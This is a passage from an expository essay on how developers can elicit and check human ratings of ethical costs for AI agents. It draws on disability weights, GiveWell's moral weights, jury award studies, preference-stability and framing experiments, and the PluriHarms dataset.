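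Sometimes the two perspectives agree. If every driver would choose a selfish setting but would prefer that all cars had an altruistic one, each has a reason to accept a common rule. But in the rescue and lane cases, one agent's choice doesn't affect the others' results, so a cautious user gains nothing when a regulator imposes the gamble.

Thoma sees drawbacks to both approaches. Acting for individuals respects reasonable disagreement about risk and suits a system in which users are responsible for what their machines do, but it almost certainly leads to more deaths overall. Acting for society saves more people, but it gives companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make, and some of the resulting choices are ones a thoughtful individual would reject. The appeal to individual choice seems weak in the lane case, since the passenger is safe whatever the car does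 and other people bear the risk.

### Moral experts and designers

An engineer who understands the falsified inspection can tell raters what might go wrong with the equipment, so it makes sense to have her brief them. But she may be no better than they are at weighing a colleague's safety against an employee's privacy. Moral philosophers have the best claim to that skill, because they spend years learning to spot bad arguments and inconsistent judgments.

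Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested one part of this claim in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). The order in which someone reads two cases does not affect which acts are right, so it should not affect an expert's verdicts. The researchers gave philosophers, other academics and people outside universities pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. One pair involved diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and pushing someone in front of it to save the five. People tend to judge the diversion more harshly if they have just read about the push. The order shifted the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

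In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issues in question gave no more stable judgments than the rest.

These experiments used a few well-known puzzles and measured whether answers were stable, not whether they were right. They weaken the case for giving a philosopher's rating extra weight just because she is a philosopher, but they give no reason to prefer the public, whose answers changed just as much. A philosopher's reasons may still be worth collecting, because other raters can examine them more fully than they can a rating alone.

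Designers can also skip the survey and supply the numbers themselves. Sweeney, in *Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI*, proposes this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI capable at all kinds of tasks. His calculator lists the kinds of value an act can build or destroy, such as lives, property, rights and pleasant experiences. It gives each a weight and recommends the act with the best expected total. Sweeney chose the relative weights by "feel", to match his own ethical intuitions, and he does not claim that those intuitions are right.

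Some of his choices are highly contestable. He counts pain at least 1,000 times as much as pleasure. He gives animals no rights, although he values their lives, and gives humans with impaired brain function the same rights as anyone else. He also expects that the value of a human life will eventually depend on several factors, including the person's earning potential and attractiveness. Some people would probably have objected to that in a public survey.

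Relying on a single author is attractive because he can explain every weight and revise those that lead to absurd results. Sweeney plans to check the calculator on as many situations as possible. But he compares its answers with the same intuitions he used to set the weights, so he can find conflicts between his intuitions but not an intuition that is simply mistaken. Other people's ratings would at least show him which of his weights are unusual.

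### Disability weights: from doctors to the public

For decades, health researchers have had to choose whether to use ratings from experts or the public. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health the world loses to each illness and injury, using disability weights that run from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). If 1,000 people live for a year with a condition weighted 0.2, the study counts 200 lost years of healthy life. It adds these to the years lost through early death to get a total in disability-adjusted life-years.

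In 1996, a small group of health professionals set the weights. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) explains this choice and the alternatives. Professionals know many conditions and can compare them. Patients know their own condition best but know less about others, and some adapt so well that they may understate what they have lost. The argument for using the public's ratings is democratic, since the weights inform public policy.

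For the 2010 edition of the study, Salomon and colleagues turned to the public, surveying 13,902 people in households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 through an open website. Each question described two people with different conditions in plain language and asked which person was healthier. The more respondents agree on an answer, the further apart the two conditions probably are in severity. Salomon and colleagues used this pattern in a statistical model to estimate the relative severity of 220 conditions.

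The researchers then compared each survey's results with the pooled results from all the surveys. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they don't do so at all. Every survey correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results except the one in Bangladesh, which correlated at 0.75. The web survey, in which 93 per cent of people had higher education, correlated at 0.89 with the survey in Tanzania, where education levels were lowest. Salomon and colleagues concluded that people across very different societies share many values about health.

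The correlation somewhat overstates the agreement, because each survey was part of the pool it was compared with. The household surveys also asked only which person was healthier. The researchers placed the conditions on the scale between full health and death using further questions that only web respondents answered, so the study can't show that villagers in Bangladesh and graduates online would trade illness against death at the same rate. Raters may also agree less about ethics, because "Which act is worse?" is a broader question than "Who is healthier?"

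Across the 126 conditions that could be matched, the new weights had a correlation of 0.70 with the old ones, and some changed dramatically.

| Condition | Earlier weight | 2010 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Untreated epilepsy | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Acute low back pain | 0.06 | 0.27 |

The change of raters may not fully explain these changes, because the questions changed too. The new survey asked about loss of health, whereas the old one had not clearly separated health from general wellbeing, which may explain part of the fall for blindness. Wording also affected the weights. When Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, rewrote the description of complete hearing loss to mention trouble communicating and relating to other people, its weight rose from 0.033 to 0.215. The forum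 post *Disability Weights* raises a different worry, that ordinary people may be even worse than experts at judging how bad a disability is. Salomon and colleagues suspect that moral disapproval raised the public's weights for drug dependence.

The 2015 update added 30,660 people from four European countries, and He, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Can global or national disability weights represent provincial level?*, object that supposedly universal weights rest mainly on North American, Australian and European answers. Local surveys give mixed results. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports a survey that put similar questions to 37,318 people. The resulting weights correlated strongly with the global ones, but 55 of 226 conditions differed by more than a factor of two. In *Disability Weights Estimates From India in 2018*, community weights from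 two states correlated at 0.82 with each other but only 0.10 with the global set. A global average can therefore be a poor guide to the judgments of the people a local system serves.

### GiveWell: staff, donors and recipients

GiveWell, which recommends charities, has to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that give poor people cash. It uses moral weights, which are numbers for how valuable one outcome is relative to another. The unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year.

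For several years, GiveWell's staff supplied the weights. GiveWell (2020) explains that they understood the question well, but they were few, had limited insight into the lives of the people the charities serve, and could swing the results by joining or leaving. The median staff member valued saving a child under five at 50 units.

In 2019 GiveWell paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to ask people who resembled the recipients how they valued different outcomes, since almost nobody had done so before. IDinsight surveyed more than 1,800 people on low incomes in four regions of Ghana and Kenya. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)* gives a budget of about $474,000 and a 35 per cent chance that the study would substantially change at least four staff members' weights. Stein and Li (2021), in *Using people's preferences and values to inform funding decisions*, report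 that respondents valued saving lives more, relative to cash, than GiveWell had assumed, and also valued young children's lives more highly relative to those of older people.

GiveWell then raised the value of saving a child under five from 50 units to 100. If a health programme would save one such child and a cash programme, at the same price, would double the consumption of 75 people for a year, this change would reverse their ranking and put the health programme first.

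The following year GiveWell asked about 70 of its largest donors which ages they would prioritise in saving lives. Its new age scale gave the donors' answers 60 per cent of the weight, an earlier set of staff weights 10 per cent, and years of life lost 30 per cent. The value of preventing a death from malaria rose from 100 to 116.9 for a child under five and fell from 100 to 83.1 for someone older. The estimated cost-effectiveness of three charities rose by 4 to 13 per cent relative to cash transfers.

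Recipients had less influence on this mixture than the percentages suggest. The staff component was one employee's weights from 2018, which were close to the median. The 30 per cent for years of life lost was partly a substitute for the African survey, whose results looked broadly similar but were too erratic to use directly. For instance, the values for seven- and eight-year-olds were far higher than those for six- and nine-year-olds. The survey's main influence was indirect, through the higher value of life that GiveWell had adopted in 2019 and kept.

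GiveWell also had trouble with respondents who valued a life at more than $10 million or refused to trade it for any amount of money. It allowed that this might be a true preference but considered it unhelpful for allocating a limited budget. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that when IDinsight tried again in 2025, with better checks on understanding and more time to think, about a quarter of its Kenyan sample still said that no number of cash recipients would outweigh one more child's life. Since the refusals persisted, they are hard to dismiss as confusion. An organisation that sets such answers aside is using its own values to judge which of the recipients' values to accept.

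### OpenAI's collective alignment project

AI companies have tried similar consultations. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and used the results to train an experimental model. Anthropic's researchers said they had chosen an earlier set of rules in "a fairly ad-hoc way", and Conitzer and colleagues consider this kind of consultation more principled.

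In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of its collective alignment project. It had asked about 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to contentious requests and explain their rankings. It compared their rankings with those implied by its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that people mostly agreed with its rules. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments and adopted some of them. It declined to relax its restrictions on political material tailored to particular audiences, citing the risk of large-scale targeting. It also put off allowing erotica for adults, although it accepted the idea in principle.

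The refusal on political material shows Thoma's problem in practice. A participant who sees one request for a persuasive letter may reasonably find it harmless, while OpenAI has to consider millions of such letters. That is a respectable reason to overrule the participants. But overruling them means that they only advised OpenAI, so the company can't cite their approval as authority for the rules on which it overruled them.

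### Children, animals and future people

Some of the hardest values for GiveWell to set concern people who could never answer a survey. For example, it valued preventing a stillbirth at 33.4 units, a number it took from donors alone because no other source covered stillbirths. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives could speak for small children and animals, whose preferences are hard to obtain.

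A representative still has to form a view of what is good for the child or animal, and people will disagree about who is suited to the job. Parents and farmers know the children and hens in their care, but parents may have competing interests and farmers profit from their hens. It is also unclear how many votes a representative should have. Suppose an AI controls the ventilation in a shed that holds 30,000 hens and employs three people. One vote per hen would make the workers' votes irrelevant, while a single vote for all the hens would give the workers a permanent majority. Choosing a number in between requires judging how much a hen's suffering matters, which is one of the things the ratings were supposed to establish.

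A planner also can't draw a representative sample of people who do not yet exist, because today's decisions affect how many of them there will be and who they are. Instead of appointing representatives, the planner could ask ordinary raters to consider future people, children and animals. That is simpler, but those groups then depend on the raters' sympathy, which may be weakest for the groups least like the raters.

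### Equal votes or votes by stake

Some raters have much more to lose from a decision than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. Suppose a delivery robot's new route saves 90 townspeople two minutes a day but blocks the path that ten care home residents use. The townspeople score the route's ethical cost at 10 and the residents score it at 80. With equal votes, the average is 17. If each resident's vote counts nine times as much, because she has nine times as much at stake, the average is 45.

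Whether weighting scores by stake is fair depends on what the scores mean. If each resident gave 80 because the route would harm her badly, the score already reflects her stake, and multiplying it by nine counts the same harm twice. If everyone was trying to judge impartially how wrong the route is, weighting doesn't double count the harm, but a large stake may make a person's judgment less impartial. Someone also has to measure the stakes, and people have an incentive to exaggerate theirs. Giving everyone an equal vote avoids disputes over stakes and treats everyone's judgment with the same respect, but it lets a mildly inconvenienced majority outvote people who stand to lose a great deal.

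In the email case, the employee who falsified the inspection may lose his job, so he has one of the largest stakes and the strongest motive to call reporting him wrong. His colleagues may be in physical danger and have the opposite motive. A developer could ask each of them how the three options would affect them, pass the answers to raters with no stake, and give those raters equal votes. This uses what the employee and his colleagues know while limiting the effect of their bias. But anyone who values ratings for democratic reasons will object that it denies a vote to the people who must live with the result.

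## Asking for a number and checking the answer

A rater in the email case can score silence from 0 to 100, say whether it is worse than reporting the employee, say how many exposed employees would be as bad as one injured colleague, or name a sum she would pay to prevent silence. All of these answers rank the acts, but only some also show how much worse one is than another.

### Why an agent needs more than a ranking

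Suppose an AI that manages a warehouse can keep the workers' breaks, shorten them or cancel them, and these options have task values of 0, 20 and 50. All the raters agree that cancelling the breaks is worst and keeping them is best. Costs of 0, 10 and 20 fit that ranking. With a penalty coefficient λ of 1, the AI would cancel the breaks, because cancelling scores 50 − 20 = 30, shortening scores 20 − 10 = 10 and keeping scores 0. Costs of 0, 10 and 90 also fit the ranking, but with them the AI would shorten the breaks. With costs of 0, 40 and 90, which fit it too, the AI would keep them.

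Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a general version of this for language models. If the training data show only which of two responses to a prompt is better, no algorithm can find the best available model for every possible set of preferences. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous error in medical advice, while another gives slightly better answers to two other prompts. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although the medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements 0.2 each. They also followed 100 test examples while training a model on ordinary comparisons. Performance improved overall but got worse on 27 per cent of the prompts, so the training was already improving some prompts at the expense of others, without data on which mattered more.

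An agent that works under a limit can manage with a ranking if raters also mark where the acts become unacceptable and the agent knows what each act will lead to. But if cancelling breaks has a 10 per cent chance of causing an injury, the agent has to average the ethical cost of an injury with that of a lost break. Averaging their ranks wouldn't work, because an act's rank depends on how many other acts are on the list.

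Some scores have meaningful differences but an arbitrary zero, like temperatures in Celsius. These scores are good enough for choosing one act from a list, since adding 50 to every cost leaves the comparisons unchanged. Comparing plans with different numbers of acts requires a true zero, because adding 50 to every cost adds 50 to a plan with one act and 150 to a plan with three. A true zero also makes it meaningful to say that one act is twice as costly as another.

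### Four forms of question

| Question | What the answers can support | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is X, from 0 to 100? | A ranking, and perhaps differences | Raters space their answers evenly |
| Which is worse, X or Y? | A ranking from one rater, differences from many answers | People agree more often when the gap is larger |
| How many cases of Y are as bad as one case of X? | Ratios | Every additional case counts the same |
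| How much would you pay to prevent X? | Ratios | Every additional dollar counts the same |

Rating scales are quick, and anchors help raters use them in the same way. On the 0 to 100 scale in *PluriHarms*, a question about the weather in Seattle marks the bottom and a request for help with trafficking children marks the top. The anchors fix only the ends, so one rater's 50 may still be another's 70. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a rating of 5 on a five-point scale doesn't mean an answer is five times as good as one rated 1. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) used a scale from −10 (very wrong) to +10 (very virtuous). This puts morally neutral acts at 0 and leaves room above them for acts that do some good, which a scale from harmless to terrible doesn't.

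Choosing between two acts spares the rater from having to find a number. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each act a score s and assumes that

P(X judged worse than Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_X − s_Y))).

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between the scores:

s_X − s_Y = ln(P / (1 − P)).

If 75 per cent of raters judge X worse than Y, the odds are 3 to 1, so the scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. If 75 per cent also judge Y worse than a third act Z, the gaps add up to about 2.2, and the model predicts that 90 per cent will judge X worse than Z. A developer can test this by asking raters to compare X with Z. The scores have no true zero, but a developer can set one by including an act that nobody minds. When raters compare every pair equally often, the scores put the acts in the same order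 as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often people prefer them.

The weak point is the assumption that the level of agreement among raters measures how much worse one act is than another. Suppose 99 per cent of raters judge stealing £20 worse than stealing £10, and 99 per cent judge murder worse than stealing £10. Taken separately, both comparisons give a gap of ln 99, or about 4.6. Adding a comparison between murder and the £20 theft would raise murder's score, but the increase would still reflect how many people agree, not how much worse murder is. Whitfill and Slocum make the same objection using a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, both of which nearly everyone would reject in favour of a correct version. They add that most preference datasets compare any two responses only once, which is not enough to estimate how often people prefer one to the other.

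Even a reliable figure of 75 per cent is ambiguous. Every rater may be unsure, with a 75 per cent chance of choosing X, or three quarters of the raters may be certain of X and the rest certain of the other answer. The formula gives 1.1 in both cases.

Scores from paired comparisons may also fail to add up when someone does two things. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten language models choose the morally better of two people, first with one act described for each person and then with two. They turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess that uses the same formula in different units. The sum of the ratings for two single acts explained 73 per cent of the variation in the ratings for people with both. But a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong scored on average 35 points above a person with two minor virtues and nearly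 the same total. On the usual Elo scale, a 35-point lead means winning about 55 per cent of comparisons, so the effect is small, though all ten models showed it. These were language models' judgements of people's characters, and 25 human participants were divided when given five such contrasts. A developer whose agent adds up ethical costs over a long task could check whether the scores add up by having raters score some combinations of acts directly.

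Asking raters to trade off numbers of people produces ratios without further modelling. A rater might say that 500 workers each losing a break would be as bad as one worker breaking a wrist. That makes the broken wrist 500 times as bad as one lost break, provided the five-hundredth lost break is as bad as the first. If she also thinks one lost break is as bad as four rude emails, then a broken wrist must be as bad as 2,000 rude emails. If she rejects that conclusion, at least one of her ratios is wrong, or the harms do not add up in this way.

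Willingness to pay uses money as the common unit. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one language model response with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 answers. In one case, replacing an error message with a full answer was valued at 6.34, compared with 0.13 for replacing an adequate answer with a more formal one. Whitfill and Slocum then trained a model to score responses so that the differences between scores matched the payments. Its error on payments not used in training was 56 per cent lower than that of a model trained only on which response people preferred, so the amounts contained information that the choices did not. Stating the amounts took the raters only about 6 to 10 per cent longer.

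But nobody actually paid, and the raters were judging the quality of answers, not the ethics of acts. Money also matters more to poor raters than to rich ones. Whitfill and Slocum correct for differences between raters by dividing each person's valuations by their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. For ethical costs, this would stop rich raters from dominating the scores, but it would also hide the difference between a person who cares deeply about every act and one who barely cares about any.

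### Agreement about outrage, disagreement about dollars

American juries already express moral judgments in money when they award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation as a punishment. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) reports an experiment on how people arrive at these sums. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) is an earlier account of the experiment and its main results, written for lawyers.

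The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each of them ten short cases in which an injured customer sued a company. The cases came in 28 versions, which differed in the size of the company and sometimes in the severity of the injury. Participants assumed that the customer had already received $200,000 in compensation. On scales from 0 to 6, one group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and another rated how severely the company deserved punishment. The third group named a sum in dollars.

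People from different groups ranked the cases almost identically on average. When the researchers compared the average punishment ratings of men and women, of ethnic groups, and of people with different incomes and levels of education, the median correlation was 0.99. Individuals within each group still varied.

To test how much a verdict depends on who is on the jury, the researchers simulated juries by drawing twelve answers at random for each of the 28 versions and taking the median. They then drew new juries for the same versions and compared the results. The correlation between the two sets was 0.87 for outrage ratings and 0.89 for punishment ratings, but only 0.42 for dollar awards. For one case with a large company and a severe injury, the median award was $2 million, with a 95 per cent range from $500,000 to $15 million. With juries of 30 people, the correlation for dollar awards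 rose to 0.80, still below the correlations for twelve people rating outrage or punishment on a scale from 0 to 6.

Sunstein and colleagues attribute the difference to what psychologists call scaling without a modulus, a reference item with an agreed number. If an experimenter says that a certain noise counts as 5, listeners can judge other noises in proportion to it. Without a modulus, each listener picks their own unit. One might call a noise 200 and a louder one 500, while another calls them 10 and 25. They agree that the second noise is two and a half times as loud, but their numbers differ by a factor of 20. Jurors have no agreed sum for a given degree of outrage, even though dollars have a fixed value in shops. The scale from 0 to 6 avoids much of this trouble because both ends are labeled and no answer can exceed 6.

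One remedy is to give raters the missing reference. Sunstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Saks and others on awards for pain and suffering, in which telling people about typical awards or showing them examples greatly reduced the variation. A developer who asks for unbounded ethical costs could likewise fix the cost of one act at 10, or divide each rater's answers by her own answer for that act. The developer needs to choose the reference act carefully, because a rater's unusual view of it would scale all her other scores by the same factor.

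The other remedy is to let people rate on the bounded scale and convert the ratings afterwards. The researchers estimated a curve relating punishment ratings to the dollar awards favoured by the whole sample, then applied it to simulated juries that had given only ratings. For the typical case, asking juries directly for dollars produced more than twice as much error as converting their ratings. The same approach would suit ethical cost scores. Many raters could use a simple scale, while a separate, larger group answered the harder questions that connect its points to lives or money. But a mistake in the conversion would affect every score, and a bounded scale can't distinguish between acts that all receive the top rating.

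Women rated the companies' conduct about half a point more outrageous than men did, although both put the cases in the same order. People also rated a case nearer the middle of the scale when they saw it alone than when they could compare it with others. Raters should therefore see a range of acts before scoring any of them, or they may give moderate scores to acts they would otherwise consider trivial or monstrous.

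All the cases involved faulty products, so the consensus may not extend to more divisive subjects. Exxon paid for the study while appealing a huge punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, though the researchers state that the company bears no responsibility for their analysis. The simulated juries also did not deliberate. Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages* describes later experiments with more than 600 mock juries and over 8,000 people, in which jurors again tended to agree about the conduct but gave erratic awards. Feigenson reports in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* that deliberation made the awards larger and more variable.

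### Asking the same people again

If a rater's judgment of an act changes from one day to the next, the developer has no stable judgment to use. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) looked for such changes by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, how many elderly people depended on them, how long they had waited, how many hours they could work afterwards, and their weight. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases came up repeatedly, with the patients and their details in a different order.

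Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of repetitions in which a participant made their usual choice. Stability was about 99 per cent on cases where almost everyone agreed, and between 86 and 88 per cent on the three contested cases. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six cases. An earlier study they cite, on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, found that 8 to 20 per cent of participants reversed their judgment.

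The closeness of the choice predicted unstable answers better than haste did. In one contested case, people took longer to depart from their usual answer (nearly 14 seconds on average) than to give it (about 9 seconds). Boerstler and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each detail, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. The closer the two patients' scores, the less stable the participant's answers tended to be. The Bradley–Terry model assumes this pattern, so some instability is useful evidence that two acts have similar costs.

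The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all pairs of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed about 80 per cent of the time, hardly more than the 73 to 75 per cent for models of different people. Part of the disagreement comes from imperfect modelling, because models of an imaginary participant who always followed the same rule agreed only 88 or 89 per cent of the time. The rest suggests that people changed how they weighed the details between sessions.

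The samples were small and American, the participants had no personal stake in the decisions, and many dropped out, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Repeating a few of the contested questions on another day would still be an easy precaution. Raters could also be allowed to say that two acts are about equally bad, since an indifferent rater may choose differently each time without having changed her mind. Boerstler and colleagues add that her indifference does not make the choice unimportant, because the two patients will care which of them gets the kidney.

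### Changing details that should not matter

Asking again can't reveal a mistake that a rater makes every time. A developer can look for such mistakes by changing something morally irrelevant and checking whether the scores change. Human raters passed one such test by Cho and colleagues, who described the same acts in correct and badly broken English. "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" got an average moral rating of 9.05 out of 10, and a version with four grammatical errors got 8.66. Across all 68 sentences, ratings for morality and grammar were almost unrelated.

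People answer less consistently when the order of the questions changes, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman found with philosophers. Wording can have an even larger effect. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, participants chose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, 72 per cent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one in three chance of saving everyone. When the researchers described the same results as deaths, only 22 per cent preferred the certain option, in which 400 people would die.

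A developer can catch these effects by randomising the order of the acts and giving each half of the raters a differently worded but equivalent description. If a hospital AI's plan gets a cost of 20 when described as "saves 200 of 600 patients" and 60 when described as "lets 400 of 600 die", the wording accounts for the 40-point difference. Averaging the two gives 40, but the ratings provide no reason to think 40 is more correct than 20 or 60. Showing both descriptions to the same people and asking them to explain any difference in their scores may be more informative, because some will notice that the descriptions are equivalent and reconsider.

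### Changing the number of victims

The opposite test is to change something that should matter and see whether the scores stay the same. In an American survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade argue in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?* (1999) that dollar answers about public issues are better understood as expressions of attitude than as economic preferences. On this account, people picture something like a single bird covered in oil and name an amount based on how bad it makes them feel.

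Such answers would badly mislead an AI that adds up costs. If raters give a cost of 70 to leaking ten patients' medical records and 78 to leaking 10,000, the AI would choose one leak of 10,000 patients' records over two leaks of ten patients' records each, since 78 is less than 140. The developer should ask different raters about each number of patients, as the bird survey did with its numbers, because a rater who sees both may adjust her answer only to appear consistent.

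A flat response isn't always an error, though. Someone can reasonably think a reckless act is equally reckless whether it injures one person or three. In the punitive damages study, a more severe injury did not make people consider the company's behaviour more outrageous, but it slightly raised their punishment ratings and increased the average award from about $728,000 to $1.17 million. The developer therefore has to decide whether the cost represents how badly the agent acts or how much harm follows, and ask raters about that. If it represents harm, raters could score the harm to one victim and the AI could multiply by the number of victims, though this makes the moral assumption that every victim counts equally.

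### When raters refuse to trade

Some people won't give a number at all. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls values "sacred" when a community treats them as too important to trade against ordinary goods such as money. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants judged a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to pay for a child's expensive transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. Tetlock calls this kind of choice, between a sacred value and money, a taboo trade-off. Participants thought worse of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time, even when he chose to save the child. They approved of long deliberation when he instead had to choose between two children, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off because both options involve sacred values.

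A rater who refuses to say how much money would justify a death may still say how many deaths of one kind would be as bad as one death of another, perhaps because she objects to pricing lives but not to comparing them. Those answers can provide ratios. If a rater rejects both comparisons, a limit on what the agent may do would represent her view better than any cost.

Offering "no amount would be enough" as a separate response keeps refusals from being mixed in with scores of 100. Discarding everyone who chooses it would be a mistake, because the average would then represent only people who are willing to trade. In IDinsight's Kenyan survey, this would have excluded about a quarter of respondents.

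### Judging a person, a machine or its designer

Raters also need to know whose behaviour they are judging. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) tested whether this changes their answers in a preregistered experiment with 1,002 US adults. In the scenario, four miners are on a runaway train that will crash and kill them unless it is diverted onto a side track, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant read one of four versions. In the first, a repairman controlled the switch, and in the second, an advanced robot did. The third added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and in the fourth, participants judged the engineers for programming it to divert the train.

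| Whose decision participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot by much the same standard, and the difference of 5.6 percentage points in the last column could easily be chance. Approval was 8 to 13 points lower when the engineers were mentioned than for the robot on its own. Three of these four differences were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and the fourth, on whether the engineers' programming was permissible, narrowly missed it. Participants were also clearly less likely to call diversion permissible for the programmed robot than for the repairman, but neither difference in judgments of what should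 happen was significant. The evidence that people hold engineers to a stricter standard than a human on the spot is therefore weaker than the evidence that mentioning the engineers changes how people judge a robot.

Chen and Xie suggest that people may accept a tragic exception but object to making it a standing rule, or that they may object to letting a machine make such decisions at all. The first explanation is in some tension with Thoma's argument that someone who sets policy for many cases has more reason to accept gambles that save more lives on average. But Thoma's cases are about how much risk to take, while this one involves deliberately killing someone who was safe, and the scenario did not say how often the robot would face the choice. A developer can't assume that presenting the choice as a policy will make raters more willing to save the larger number.

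The experiment used one artificial dilemma and an American sample, and it did not specify whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data. Of the 333 participants who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 still said it should happen. A survey that asks whether an act is permissible may therefore produce a different limit from one that asks what the agent should do.

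In the email case, a developer could ask how wrong it would be for a colleague to report the employee, for an AI to report him, or for the company to program its AI to report misconduct it finds in private messages. The last question is closest to the developer's actual decision, but raters may also judge the monitoring of everyone's messages, not just the single report. Giving each wording to a random third of the raters would show whether the wording affects their answers. If it does, the developer could ask about the monitoring policy and the individual report separately, and use the answer about monitoring to decide whether the AI should read the messages at all.

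## Separating error from moral and cultural disagreement

People answer even a well-designed question differently. Suppose 100 raters score the ethical cost of two things that a school's AI could tell a pupil's parents. All the raters give 50 to telling the parents that his grades are falling. For telling them that he has stopped going to prayers, half the raters give 5 and half give 95. Both acts have a mean score of 50, so an AI that receives only the mean will treat them alike, even though no rater thinks 50 is right for the prayers.

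The difference shows up in the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. It is 0 for the grades and 45 for the prayers. In the email case, silence has a mean cost of about 36 and a standard deviation of about 37, because the three groups gave it 10, 20 and 100. A developer should look more closely at an act with a large standard deviation, but can't tell from that number whether the raters were careless, understood the question differently, believed different things about the world or had different values.

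### Noise and lasting differences

Asking the same people again separates random variation in a person's answers from differences that last. Suppose scores for an act vary across people with a standard deviation of 25, and one person's repeated answers vary with a standard deviation of 10. If the noise in a person's answers is unrelated to her settled view, the variances add up:

total variance = variance of settled views + variance of noise.

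The total variance is 25² = 625 and the noise variance is 10² = 100, so noise accounts for 16 per cent of the total. The remaining 525 comes from lasting differences between people, which have a standard deviation of about 23.

Two answers from each rater are enough to estimate the noise. The developer squares the difference between a rater's two answers, halves the square because both answers contain noise, and averages over all raters. A rater who says 40 one week and 54 the next contributes 14² / 2 = 98.

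Recruiting more raters doesn't make them agree. With 2,500 raters, the mean in this example would be accurate to within about one point, but the standard deviation would still be 25. Asking each rater four times and averaging the answers would reduce the noise variance from 100 to 25 and leave the other 525 units of variance unchanged.

Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. Raters who reconsider a case and change their minds make it look larger, because the calculation counts the change as noise. The noise also differs between acts. In the kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, people changed their answers more often on contested cases, so a noise estimate from easy cases would be too low for hard ones.

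### Disagreement within one country

*PluriHarms* collected harm ratings for prompts chosen to bring out disagreement. A language model wrote eleven versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from innocent (level 0) to plainly harmful (level 1). An algorithm then selected 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, mostly from the middle of the range. Each of 100 raters scored all 150 for how harmful it would be if an AI gave a helpful and accurate response. The study then tested how well different kinds of information predicted these 15,000 ratings.

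| Information used | Variance in ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |
| Traits of the rater | 2.3% |
| Traits of the rater and their interactions with one another | 6.9% |
| Features of the prompt and traits of the rater | 30.7% |

The prompt features included the type of harm and the values at stake. Prompts that involved harm to children, self-harm or crime tended to get higher scores. The traits included demographics, moral outlook and empathy. People who had encountered more abuse online or used social media more gave higher scores, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Some traits interacted, meaning that the effect of one depended on another. For example, a caring and open-minded outlook made more difference to the scores of educated raters. Some traits also changed people's reactions to particular harms, but these effects were small.

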